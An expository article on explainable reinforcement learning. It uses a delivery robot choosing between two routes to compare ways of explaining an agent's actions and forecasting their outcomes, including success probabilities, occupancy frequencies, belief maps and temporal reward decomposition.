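# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent's actions and their outcomes

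## What it means to explain an action and its outcome

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number, called a reward, that measures how good or bad the result was, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used the method in games, robotics and other tasks that require a series of decisions. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make the behaviour of these agents understandable to people.

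Explanations are needed because a trained agent is often a large neural network, and nobody can read its reasons from its numerical parameters. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that without some account of how an agent works, people find it hard to intervene when they should or to trust that the agent will act safely. Many methods show which parts of the agent's input influenced its choice. Others explain an action by what was likely to follow it and, once the action is over, try to establish what it caused.

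### A robot at a fork

For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between two routes to the same door. The short route takes one step and reaches the door with probability 0.8. The long route takes three steps and reaches it with probability 0.9. If the robot doesn't reach the door, it crashes. The robot receives a reward of 10 for arriving, −30 for crashing and −1 for each step. It takes every step of its chosen route whether or not it crashes.

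The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the fork. An *action* is something it can do in that state, such as going short or going long. The *outcome* is what then happens in the environment, such as arriving, crashing or taking three steps. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to the outcome. A different designer could have set the penalty for a crash to 5, which would have changed the reasons for the robot's actions even though the corridors were the same.

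A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which the agent picks an action in each state. To say how good a policy is, one adds up the rewards that it collects. Kevin Murphy, in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines the return as the sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task might go on for ever, and it makes the agent prefer to reach its goal sooner. Where the length of the task is known in advance, γ can simply be 1. The robot's trip is over in three steps at most, so its rewards count in full whenever they come.

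The *action value*, written Q(s,a), is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. For the robot the sums are short:

- short route: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 1
- long route: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 3 = 3

The robot's policy is to take the action with the higher value, so it goes the long way.

These values are averages, and no single trip yields a reward of 3. A trip by the long route yields 7 if the robot arrives and −33 if it crashes. The long route is the better choice, but the robot still crashes on one trip in ten. A good explanation of why it chose that route doesn't explain the crash, which is one reason to explain a choice separately from its outcome.

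The example is also simpler than most real cases in two respects. First, a trained agent has only estimates of its action values, which can be wrong. Second, the robot makes only one decision, so the words "then following the policy" barely matter. In a game of several hundred moves, the value of the first move depends on all the agent's later moves, so anyone explaining the first move has to predict what the agent will do as well as how its surroundings will change.

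### Why actions over time are a different problem

Much of the work on explaining machine learning developed around classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier's task ends once it labels a photograph "cat", and the next photograph is unrelated. Finding the part of the picture responsible for the label is mostly enough to explain it.

An agent's inputs, by contrast, are connected, because its present state results from what it did in the previous one. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, base their case for a separate field on this connection. The passage from a state, through an action, to the next state is a transition, and a sequence of transitions can be used to explain causally how the agent got where it is or where an action leads. Dazeley and colleagues add that the next state follows from the action alone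 only in a fully deterministic world. Otherwise, it can also depend on events such as wheels slipping or other people using the corridor.

Agents also differ from classifiers in that they act for reward, which may arrive many actions after the one that earned it. The reason for an action therefore often lies in states that the agent has not yet reached. Dazeley and colleagues recall the 37th move in the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised the commentators and changed the course of the game. David Silver, a researcher at DeepMind, reportedly had no idea why the program had made it until he looked into the calculations. Showing which stones had most influenced the choice would probably have helped only a little, because people wanted to know what the move was meant to achieve.

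### One decision explained twice

Suppose the robot's camera shows a wet patch on the short route, and someone asks why the robot went the long way.

One answer is that the robot took the long way because of the wet patch. If an engineer blanks out that part of the image, the robot takes the short way, while blanking out the posters on the wall makes no difference. This is a *perception explanation*, which describes what the agent observed and which features of the state affected its choice.

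Another answer is that the robot reaches the door nine times in ten by the long route and eight times in ten by the short one, and that a crash is bad enough to justify taking two more steps for the extra safety. This is a *behaviour explanation*, an account of why the agent chose an action and how that action affected the outcome.

Both explanations can be true of the same decision, but neither can replace the other. Someone told only about the wet patch has to guess why the designers wanted the robot to avoid wet floors. If they are told only the odds, they cannot tell whether the robot responds to water or to lighting that happened to accompany water during training, which an engineer needs to know.

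The same gap appears in published examples. A common form of perception explanation is the saliency map, an image of the agent's input with the influential parts shaded. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reproduces one for an agent that has just moved right in the arcade game Ms Pac-Man. The shading covers Ms Pac-Man and the pills along the path to the right, but not the icon for a spare life. The map shows only which parts of the image influenced the move, so a reader who concludes that the agent went right in order to eat the pills has supplied the purpose. Milani and colleagues regard saliency as insufficient for explaining these agents, largely because the conclusions people draw from the maps are highly subjective.

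The tools for explaining an agent's perception are largely the same as those for explaining classifiers, but research on classifiers has not solved the problem for agents. Dazeley and colleagues note that two states that look almost alike may call for different actions, and that similar-looking states may be far apart in time. Explaining an agent's behaviour, by contrast, raises questions specific to reinforcement learning.

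### A chain borrowed from everyday explanation

Dazeley and colleagues drew on psychology to organise those questions. They argued that researchers mostly build explanations for themselves, to help with debugging, and that explanations like the ones people give each other would serve ordinary users better. They took a model of such explanations from Böhm and Pfister (2015), *How people explain their own and others’ behavior*.

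Böhm and Pfister propose that people sort both behaviour and its causes into seven categories: goals, lasting dispositions, temporary states such as fear or boredom, intentional actions, outcomes, uncontrollable events, and attributes of whatever the behaviour is directed at, such as the difficulty of an exam. People link these categories by rules, for example that goals cause actions, temporary states cause goals, and actions or events cause outcomes. The rules chain together, so a remote cause can explain an action through the steps in between.

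Two experiments mostly support the model. In one, 50 psychology students explained 20 short descriptions of behaviour in their own words, and at least two of three raters agreed on a category for 91.3% of the thousand explanations. As the model predicts, the students used goals mainly to explain actions, which accounted for 28 of the 39 explanations that named a goal. Yet they explained actions by temporary states about twice as often as by goals (60 times out of 184), and when they explained outcomes they named an action only 12 times out of 178. They cited earlier outcomes and lasting dispositions far more often. The students could give only one explanation each time, and the outcomes were things like passing an exam or getting a job, so this result doesn't seriously undermine the model, but it does suggest that an action is not the first cause people think of when they explain an outcome.

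In the other experiment, 22 students had ten seconds to give an explanation of the type shown on a screen. When the model has no link between the behaviour and that type of cause, they gave an average of 0.64 explanations out of a possible three. When it has a link, they averaged between 2.05 and 2.38 and were about a second faster. Contrary to prediction, students were no slower to give remote causes than direct ones, and they gave slightly more of them. Böhm and Pfister suggest that a direct cause may seem too obvious to mention. This is relevant to robots too, since nobody at the fork needs to be told that the robot went down the corridor because its goal was to reach the door.

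Dazeley and colleagues adapt this network to agents as the Causal XRL Framework, where XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning. A journal version followed in 2023. Perception replaces the attributes of the exam or the picture. Temporary states are renamed *dispositions*, because "state" already has a technical meaning. Examples are a changed parameter or a safety threshold that the agent has just passed. The original network's lasting dispositions become *expectations*, meaning what the people around the agent expect of it. The chain runs from perception and expectation, through disposition and goal, to action and outcome, and outside events can intervene.

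Their human example is someone who trips. The person is clumsy, fears injury, tries to stop the fall, puts out a hand and ends up with scratches. When asked about the scratches, the person may tell the whole story or just answer "I tripped" and let the listener fill in the rest. One could tell a similar story about a more elaborate delivery robot. It senses that its battery is low enough to cross a safety threshold, so it changes its goal from fast delivery to safe delivery and sets off on the long route. Then somebody opens a door in front of it.

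Most existing agents have one goal, fixed in advance by the reward, and no separate model of outside events. Dazeley and colleagues offer a simplified framework for these agents, with only perception, action and outcome, and they hold that it covers most current work. The robot at the fork fits this framework. Its goal never changes, so there is no choice of goal to explain. Perception and behaviour explanations for such an agent are both "zero-order", the lowest level on the scale Dazeley and colleagues use, because they don't explain the agent's intentions. Higher levels would add the agent's current goal, its predictions of what other actors intend, and its beliefs about what those actors expect.

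The borrowed chain was meant as a plan for research and contains no procedure for computing an explanation. Böhm and Pfister also acknowledge that they describe a folk theory, which might be completely wrong as a science of human behaviour. An explanation in this form will feel natural to people, which is useful, but it will be true of an agent only if the agent has parts that correspond to the links in the chain. Two stored numbers, 1 and 3, are enough to make the robot take the long route, and neither is a disposition.

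Another problem with the simplified version is that, without events, it can only represent bad luck as part of the link between action and outcome. The robot's crash on the long route then seems to be caused by its action, though a person would more naturally blame the door.

### Four questions about an action

Within the simplified framework, Dazeley and colleagues list the questions that an explanation might answer. Four of them have two versions, one about what the agent perceived and one about what it did.

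| Type of question | About perception | About action |
|---|---|---|
| Introspective | How did the perceived state contribute to the choice? | Why did the agent choose this action? |
| Contrastive | Why did the perceived state not lead to another action? | Why did it not choose another action? |
| Influenced | How did the perceived state affect the outcome? | How did the action affect the outcome? |
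| Counterfactual | What would the agent have had to perceive to choose differently? | What earlier behaviour would have led to a different choice? |

One explanation for why a robot took the long route is that this route had the highest action value. The explanation is correct but nearly useless, because it applies to every action of any agent that picks its best action. If the long route has a value of 3 and the rejected route has a value of 1, the 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the 1. Explaining why an agent chose one action therefore tends to become explaining why it didn't choose another.

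Researchers therefore call the action the agent took the *fact* and the alternative someone compares it with the *foil*. A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason the agent chose the fact rather than the foil. If the robot took the long route and the foil is the short one, the explanation might be that the short route would have saved two steps but raised the chance of a crash from one in ten to two in ten. The robot has only one possible foil, but a car that can turn its steering wheel to any angle has infinitely many, so a person or program has to pick one that the listener cares about.

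People usually ask how an action affected the outcome after the event. If the robot took the long route and arrived, its choice determined that the trip would take three steps instead of one, but only raised its chance of arriving from 0.8 to 0.9. It would probably have arrived by the short route too. The explanation "It arrived because it took the long route" doesn't distinguish between determining an outcome and making it more likely, so a listener may well think that the short route would have ended in a crash.

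The remaining question is what the robot could have done earlier to make the short route the better choice. If the short route succeeded with some other probability p, its value would be 10p − 30(1 − p) − 1, or 40p − 31, which exceeds the long route's value of 3 when p is above 0.85. An answer therefore has to name an earlier action that would have raised p above 0.85. Perhaps the robot could have cleared a box out of the corridor on a previous trip, though its choice would change only if its state included whether the box was there. The perception version of the question is easy to confuse with this one, but an engineer can answer it by editing the camera image until the choice changes. That doesn't show whether any behaviour of the robot could have produced such an image, which is a serious omission for someone who wants the robot to act differently next week.

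All four questions are about a single decision. People also ask about patterns of behaviour over many episodes, such as why the robot nearly always avoids a certain corridor.

### How much work there is

The most recent large count, which Saulières published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, covers papers up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain. It lists 176 works that explain an agent's policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions. These add up to more than the 238 papers that Saulières places directly in the field because some works appear under more than one heading.

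Among the works on single actions, Saulières lists 54 under feature importance, which is close to what Dazeley and colleagues mean by explaining perception, and 31 under expected outcomes, which justify an action by its likely future effects. Four more works use both approaches, which brings the count to 89, although the stated total is 90. Saliency maps account for 32 of the feature-importance works, but they work only for agents whose input is an image. Of the expected-outcome works, about half describe the state that an action leads to, ten describe the reward it should bring, and five describe a whole sequence of future events.

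Perception explanations therefore outnumber behaviour explanations by somewhat less than two to one, but the ratio depends on how the works are classified. Five of the works under feature importance explain why the agent chose one action rather than another by presenting an altered state in which it would have chosen differently. That question is typical of behaviour explanations, but the answer is the kind that perception explanations give. Six of the 13 works on sequences compare what the agent did with a run in which it acted otherwise. This is behaviour explanation by any reasonable standard, yet these works are not among the 90. Policies that take the form of a readable decision tree are also left out, even though anyone can trace a single action through the tree. The counts also measure how much research exists, not how well the explanations work. Fewer than a quarter of the 238 papers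 include a user study, and just as few compare their explanations with those of another method.

Other surveys divide the field differently, and Saulières acknowledges that researchers have no agreed scheme. Milani and colleagues use three groups. The first covers the features behind a single action, the second covers explanations based on the agent's training or the components of its decision problem, and the third covers long-term behaviour. The second group includes methods that report an action's chance of success, methods that split the reward into parts, and methods that trace a decision back to particular training experiences. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead divides methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. An engineer who wants to know which part of the system to change may find either arrangement more useful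 than the division between perception and behaviour. But for the person waiting at the door, who wants to know why the robot is taking so long, both spread the relevant methods across several categories.

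## Forecasting what follows an action

One way to explain to the person at the door why the robot took the long route is to describe what was likely to follow from that choice. The robot's action values, 3 for the long route and 1 for the short one, are forecasts of a kind, but each reduces everything that might follow to a single number.

Actions with different possible outcomes can all have a value of 3. The long route has this value because the robot arrives with probability 0.9 after three steps. A safe route of seven steps would also have a value of 3, since 10 − 7 = 3, as would a one-step route with a 0.85 probability of arrival, since 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30 − 1 = 3. The three routes are equal by action value, but their differences would matter to a customer in a hurry or the owner of a fragile parcel.

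Several methods recover what the sum of rewards leaves out. Some forecast whether the agent will succeed, and others forecast where it will go or when its rewards will come. Which of them an engineer can use often depends on factors such as whether the agent is still in training, whether a simulator exists and whether the task has few enough states to list.

### The chance of success

The simplest forecast is the probability that the agent will complete its task if it takes a given action. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) proposes three ways to estimate it. The explanations are meant for people who know nothing about reinforcement learning, who would understand a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal but not an action value of −0.181.

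The most direct method is to count. During each episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task, the program lists every pair of state and action that the agent goes through. It keeps a running total of how often the agent has used each pair. If the episode ends at the goal, the program goes back through the list and credits every pair on it with a success. The estimate is then

P(s,a) = successful uses of a in s ÷ all uses of a in s

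If the robot has gone the long way 200 times and arrived 180 times, the estimated probability of arriving is 0.9. Cruz and colleagues put memory use on the order of s × a × l × n, for s states, a actions per state and n episodes of average length l, so it keeps growing during training. That looks too high, because their pseudocode empties the list at the start of each episode, and two tables of totals plus one episode's list would seem to be enough. The method works only if the agent meets the same states repeatedly, which rules out camera images.

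Another method is to learn the probability alongside the action value. The program keeps a second table and updates it after every step:

P(s,a) ← P(s,a) + α[φ + P(s′,a′) − P(s,a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α is the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimate), and φ is 1 if the step completed the task and 0 otherwise. This is the rule the agent uses to learn its action values, with φ in place of the reward and no discount factor. Suppose the estimate for the last step of the long route is 0.5 and α is 0.1. An arrival raises it to 0.55, a crash lowers it to 0.45, and over later trips the change spreads back to the estimate at the fork. The method stores one extra number for each pair of state and action, which doubles the size of the agent's table. An agent that works from images would need a second neural network instead.

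The remaining method uses a formula and no extra memory at all. Suppose the only reward is a prize R at the end of the task, n steps away. Discounting shrinks it once per step, so Q(s,a) ≈ Rγⁿ, and anyone who knows Q and R can solve for the distance n. Cruz and colleagues then convert distance into a success estimate:

P(s,a) ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q(s,a)/R) + 1)

They cut the result off at 0 and 1. The term σ is the share of moves that go astray by chance.

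The conversion from distance to probability is the weak point. Cruz and colleagues chose the ½ and the added 1 to make the curve resemble the results of the other two methods, and did not derive them from the laws of probability. With R = 10 and σ = 0, the formula gives the robot a 74% chance of success by the long route and 50% by the short one, while the true figures are 90% and 80%. The formula ranks the routes correctly but more than doubles the gap between them.

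### How closely the three estimates agree

Cruz and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated building with six rooms. A robot starts in one room and can reach a table in the last room by either of two symmetrical paths. Each of the four rooms in between has an exit that ends the attempt in failure. The reward is 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving. The researchers trained 20 agents for 300 episodes and used the counting method as the standard because its numbers come directly from the agent's experience. As a control, they also compared the standard with a copy of it that had random noise added.

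The table gives the mean squared difference from the counting method for actions in the starting room. Smaller is better.

| Method | Moves always work | One move in ten goes astray |
|---|---|---|
| Learned probability | 0.011 to 0.018 | 0.015 to 0.017 |
| Formula | 0.007 to 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.007 |
| Noisy copy of the counts | 0.019 to 0.025 | 0.017 to 0.027 |

Cruz and colleagues conclude that both alternatives can replace counting, and they favour the formula because it uses the fewest resources and comes closest to the standard. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A difference of 0.017 corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points, and for one of the three actions in the unreliable building, the learned probability was slightly further from the standard than the noisy copy was.

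The starting room is also an easy place to agree, because every action there ends up with about the same chance of success. An appendix reports the estimates for the room to its left, where going left means leaving the building:

| Action | Counting | Learned | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right, towards the goal | 86.91% | 93.75% | 85.93% |
| Go left, out of the building | 4.76% | 14.60% | 22.67% |

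In this version, the robot moves in its intended direction 90% of the time, so the true chance of success after heading for the exit cannot be above 10%. The learned estimate exceeds that limit, and the formula's estimate is more than twice the limit. All three still rank the actions correctly, but a person who hears "22.67%" will take it as a real probability.

The standard is also flawed, because its counts keep all past results and so mix the trained agent's with those from early training, when it performed poorly. When the learned probabilities came out higher, Cruz and colleagues attributed this to the missing discount factor. But a probability shouldn't be discounted, and the difference may mean that the counts were out of date, in which case the learned estimates would be more accurate than the standard.

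In a harder task, where a robot arm sorted six objects using camera images, only the formula was practical. It estimated a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left. There was no independent estimate to compare these with.

The learned probability is the best choice for most purposes, provided an engineer can add it during training. Counting suits small tasks with complete logs, ideally with the early episodes left out. The formula is suitable only when nothing but the agent's action values is available, and only for a rough ranking in a task with a single reward at the end.

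### When the agent takes the less likely route

Now raise the cost of each step at the fork from 1 to 3 and leave everything else alone. The values become:

- short route: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 − 3 = −1
- long route: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 9 = −3

The robot now takes the short route because the long route's two extra steps add a penalty of 6, while its extra safety is worth only 4. The short route's 80% chance of reaching the door doesn't explain the choice, since the long route offers 90%. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the chance of success can't express the reason, because it doesn't measure the penalty for each step.

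The experiment with the six rooms could hardly have exposed the problem. Its only rewards were 1 for success and −1 for failure, so the undiscounted action value is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of success, and a higher value always means a higher chance of success. Many real tasks also penalize time, energy use or wear, and in those tasks the action with the highest value may not be the one most likely to succeed.

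The formula also has a problem at this fork, because a negative number has no logarithm. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, got negative values with a simulated drone that searches for a mailbox and loses points for moving away from it. They rescaled the action values in each state so that the lowest observed value was near zero and the highest was near the maximum reward. The formula then gave a 97% chance of success for going left and 88% for going right, which could justify going left.

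If −1 and −3 are the only values recorded at the fork, this rescaling gives the short route a success probability near 100% and the long route a probability near 0. The true probabilities are 80% and 90%, so even the order is wrong. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge the related flaw that an agent could receive high probabilities without ever having learned its task. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (2021) extends the formula to tasks that go on indefinitely by replacing the final prize with the largest reward available in any one step, but it is hard to say what "success" would mean in such tasks.

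### How often the agent will reach a rewarding state

A forecast that covers everything the reward depends on doesn't have this blind spot. Khan, Poupart and Black had proposed one a decade earlier in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2009). A Markov decision process describes a task mathematically as states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In a factored one, each state is a list of named variables, such as the number of courses a student has passed and the current term.

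Their forecast is the number of times the agent can expect to visit each state, which they call its occupancy frequency:

λ(s′) = δ(s′,s₀) + γ Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, π(s)) λ(s)

The term δ is 1 for the starting state s₀ and 0 for every other state, π(s) is the action that the policy picks in state s, and Pr is the probability of moving from s to s′ under that action. To find how often the agent visits a state, multiply how often it visits each state leading there by the chance of moving from that state to this one, and add the results. The value is exactly the sum of each state's frequency times its reward. For the robot's long route, 0.9 arrivals, 0.1 crashes and 3 steps give a value of 9 − 3 − 3 = 3.

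Khan and colleagues put these numbers into three sentence templates. The templates state about how many times an action leads to a certain situation and, where applicable, that this number is higher or lower than for any other action. With a step cost of 3, such a sentence could report that the short route takes one step and the long route three. The explanation based on the chance of success left out this reason.

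A complete list of frequencies would be unreadable, so their program includes only some of them. It ranks the products of frequency and reward by how much each contributes and adds them to the explanation one at a time. It stops when the selected products are enough to prove the action best, even assuming the lowest possible reward for every omitted one. The explanation is then "sufficient", because it proves the action optimal in the model, and "minimal", because no shorter explanation would.

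They tried this on two tasks. One was recommending university courses, using a model built from the records of 14,000 students. Of 182 explanations, 134 needed one item and the other 48 needed two. The other task was guiding people with dementia through washing their hands, with explanations meant for the caregiver. None of the 382 explanations for this task needed more than six of the 19 possible items. Explanations were longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

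The wording can mislead because the frequencies are discounted. In the handwashing task, one explanation for doing nothing was that it would lead to the situation "no prompt" about 12.71 times. The task runs for up to 100 steps, but with a discount factor of 0.95, the frequencies add up to only about 20. A caregiver who reads 12.71 as a count out of 100 will badly underestimate how often the situation is expected to occur. Khan and colleagues accept that discounted numbers may need explaining, and they suggest reading the discount as a 5% chance at each step that the task stops.

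The templates are also less precise than the numbers. One explanation said that a recommended course would lead to finishing the required courses about 0.86 times, "which is as high as any other action". The program uses that phrase whenever the recommended action's figure is less than twice the next highest, so it can describe either a tie or a gap as wide as 0.86 to 0.44.

This method needs a complete model of the task, with a transition probability for every action and variables whose names the listener understands. It doesn't need access to training, because the program computes the best policy from the model. It suits planning and advice systems, which start with a model, but most reinforcement learning agents learn because nobody has such a model.

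### A map learned during training

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, learn a similar forecast from experience. For every pair of state and action, they keep a "belief map", which records how often the agent can expect to use every other pair from then on. Each time the agent updates an action value, it updates the matching map too:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1(s,a) + γH(s′,a*) − H(s,a)]

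H(s,a) is the whole map for action a in state s. 1(s,a) is a map with 1 at the pair (s,a) and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. The rule has the same form as the one for action values, except that 1(s,a), which counts one visit to the pair, replaces the reward.

If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, multiplying the map by the rewards gives the estimated action value at every moment of training, including any errors in that estimate. Yau and colleagues prove this by induction. The two sides are equal at the start, when both are zero, and each update changes them by the same amount because the two update rules match.

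Yau and colleagues argue that an agent's expected future states need to be recorded during training, because no method can, in general, recover them from action values afterwards. They imagine an agent that can go up or down and then choose between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1. Both first moves have a value of 2, since the agent will take the better reward either way, so the values alone don't show which path it expected to follow. Their taxi experiment produced a real case, in which the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good routes.

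The argument is sound, but it applies only to what someone can infer from action values alone. Anyone with the trained policy and a simulator can run the agent and watch where it goes. Yau and colleagues compare their maps with such simulations. The two can differ, because a simulation forecasts what the agent will do now, while a map records what the agent learned to expect during training.

Their blackjack agents show why the difference is useful. One agent learned from a small, fixed collection of past hands and stopped drawing cards too early. Its map overstated the chance of going over 21 with another card, which explains why it stopped early. A simulation with a fair deck would have forecast the real chance, so it would not have explained the agent's behavior.

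The maps take a lot of memory. The taxi task has 500 states and six actions, so the agent can run on 3,000 action values, but a full map for each state-action pair takes 9 million numbers in total. Yau and colleagues also trained neural networks to approximate the maps, but networks start from random values, so the proof fails at its first step. They warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute to the agent an intention it never had and to misplace the blame for an accident. Their method is best for finding faults in a small task whose states fit on a diagram, when the engineer is willing to retrain the agent from scratch. For larger tasks, Yau and colleagues suggest mapping human concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of raw states.

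### When the rewards will come

A forecast can be much smaller if it leaves out the states and keeps only the timing of rewards. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single action value with a list of the rewards expected now, one step later, and so on for N steps, with a last entry for everything after that. The entries add up to the ordinary action value, so the agent can still choose its actions as before.

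Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which look almost the same. The lists do not:

- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The drone goes down because the coins come sooner. Before discounting, the two totals are equal.

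To learn the list, the program compares each state with the one after it. A reward due in three steps is due in two after the agent takes a step, so the program trains each entry after the first on the discounted previous entry of the next state's list. It trains the first entry on the reward the agent actually receives. Towers and colleagues found that they had to correct each entry separately, because the entries did not settle on the right values when they corrected only the total.

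They applied the method to agents that others had trained on Atari games. An existing agent served as teacher, and a new network with a longer output learned to imitate it before practising on its own. With 25 entries, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms Pac-Man, against 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for their teachers. Training took only about seven hours on one graphics processor, though it ran about 10% slower than usual. The forecasts come from the new agent, whose action values were close to the teacher's but not identical, so they explain the original agent only approximately.

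In Space Invaders, the forecast showed a peak in reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the player can shoot. The peaks were sharp at 6 and 15 steps ahead and blurred beyond 23. Because each reward in this game counts as 1 for the agent, the height of a peak can be read as the agent's confidence that it will score then.

That reading fails when rewards have different sizes or signs. Suppose the delivery robot receives the penalty for a crash at the end of its trip. With a penalty of 1 per step, its list of expected rewards for the long route is −1, −1, 5. The 5 is the sum of 9 for the likely arrival, −3 for the possible crash and −1 for the step, so the list doesn't show that a crash is possible. An expected reward of 0 could even come from a 75% chance of gaining 10 and a 25% chance of losing 30.

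The method requires an agent that uses a value function, and either access to the agent's training or the means to retrain it. It works with images, unlike the tables of Yau and colleagues. For long tasks, an engineer can make each entry cover several steps, though this makes the forecast coarser. The method is the natural choice for questions about timing, such as why an agent passes up a reward that seems within reach.

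### What will happen at each step

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, keep the timing but let the user decide what to forecast. Their expected future outcome is

O_h(s,a) = the average value of the outcome o at h steps after taking action a in state s

when the agent follows its policy from then on. The outcome can be a reward. It can also be an event, which counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and then the average is simply the probability of the event at that step.

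For the fork, counting the first move as step 1, the forecasts are as follows.

| Forecast for steps 1, 2 and 3 | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.9 |
| Chance of crashing | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.1 |
| Expected reward if a step costs 1 | 1, 0, 0 | −1, −1, 5 |
| Expected reward if a step costs 3 | −1, 0, 0 | −3, −3, 3 |

The chances of arriving and crashing stay the same when the penalty for each step changes. An engineer who has forecasts for a complete set of events, each with a fixed reward, can therefore calculate the expected rewards by multiplying each forecast by the reward for that event. A different method, reward decomposition, splits an action value into named parts to show which penalty determined the agent's choice.

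Learning these forecasts directly would require long runs in which the agent follows its policy after every possible first action, including actions that it never takes. Ruggeri and colleagues instead learn running totals, which estimate how often an event will occur within a given number of steps. Each total is learned from the one for a horizon one step shorter, and the difference between the two gives the forecast for a single step. On the long route, the expected number of arrivals is 0.9 within three steps and zero within two, so the chance of arriving at step 3 is 0.9. The program can learn from exploratory behaviour as well as from the policy's own runs. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates become exact if the states fit in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

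One test of the method used a taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and one move in ten fails because of traffic. With ten units, the forecast showed a pickup at step 4 or 5 and a drop-off at step 9 or 10. With nine, it showed refuelling first, between steps 4 and 12, and the pickup from about step 18. Comparing the forecasts for these nearly identical states revealed the fuel level at which the policy switched plans.

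Another state resembles the robot's short route, but the risk is starker. The policy moved the taxi south even though the forecast gave it about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Moving east to refuel first carried a comparable risk and made the trip longer. A success probability alone would have made the choice to go south look reckless or arbitrary. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that an engineer who dislikes such behaviour could use these forecasts to adjust the penalty for running out of fuel.

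The task was small enough to compute the correct probabilities and compare them with the forecasts. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, and the paper calls the explanations reliable. These averages make the method look better than it is, since most events have almost no chance of happening at most steps. The largest single errors were between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose and between 0.2 and 0.78 for actions it did not choose. The forecasts are therefore least dependable for rejected actions, which matter most to someone asking why the agent didn't act differently.

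The forecast also has to stop after some number of steps, H. For outcomes between −1 and 1, the discounted outcomes beyond that point add up to at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) in size, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, a forecast of 30 steps leaves out at most 0.42. With 0.99, the limit is 74, which is too large to be useful unless the task is sure to end sooner. The method suits tasks with few states and events that people can name, where an engineer can train one extra predictor per event. Ruggeri and colleagues leave continuous tasks, such as tuning a radio network, to future work.

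### Forecasts for an agent that nobody will retrain

Many agents are already trained, and their owners don't want to retrain them. If a simulator exists, the obvious approach is to run the agent forward in it. *TalkToAgent* (2025) does this as part of a system that answers users' questions using language models. It simulates the most probable future after an action and uses it to split the action value over time.

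A forecast that shows only the most probable future can be seriously misleading. On both of the robot's routes, the most probable trip ends at the door. With a step cost of 1, that trip earns 9 by the short route and 7 by the long one, so the robot's choice of the long route looks like a mistake because the forecast leaves out the crashes that justify it. Ruggeri and colleagues likewise object that most-probable futures can leave out a large share of what might happen.

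Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, sample many futures instead. Their program draws actions from the policy, simulates the states that follow, and repeats this to build a tree of possible futures up to a fixed depth. They demonstrate it on traffic signals and prove that, with enough samples, the tree identifies the policy's most probable action, provided there is only one. Any sampling method can miss rare events. A tree built from 20 trips by the long route would contain no crash about 12% of the time. Still, sampling is the first thing to try for a trained agent with a good simulator, because it needs neither retraining nor a list of states.

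When no good simulator is available, an agent's internal workings may help with forecasting. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared agents that compute an explicit plan with agents that do not. The plans were far more useful for predicting future actions than the other agents' neural activity. Predictions based on plans were also less affected by a poor model of the environment than predictions based on simulation, though results for predicting events were mixed.

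The evidence is more mixed for agents with no explicit plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attempts to predict an agent's actions up to ten steps ahead by applying simple linear classifiers to its internal activity. The classifiers did only slightly better than a baseline. The agent had an internal plan, but not as a list of moves, and it was usually unclear which of several planned paths it would take.

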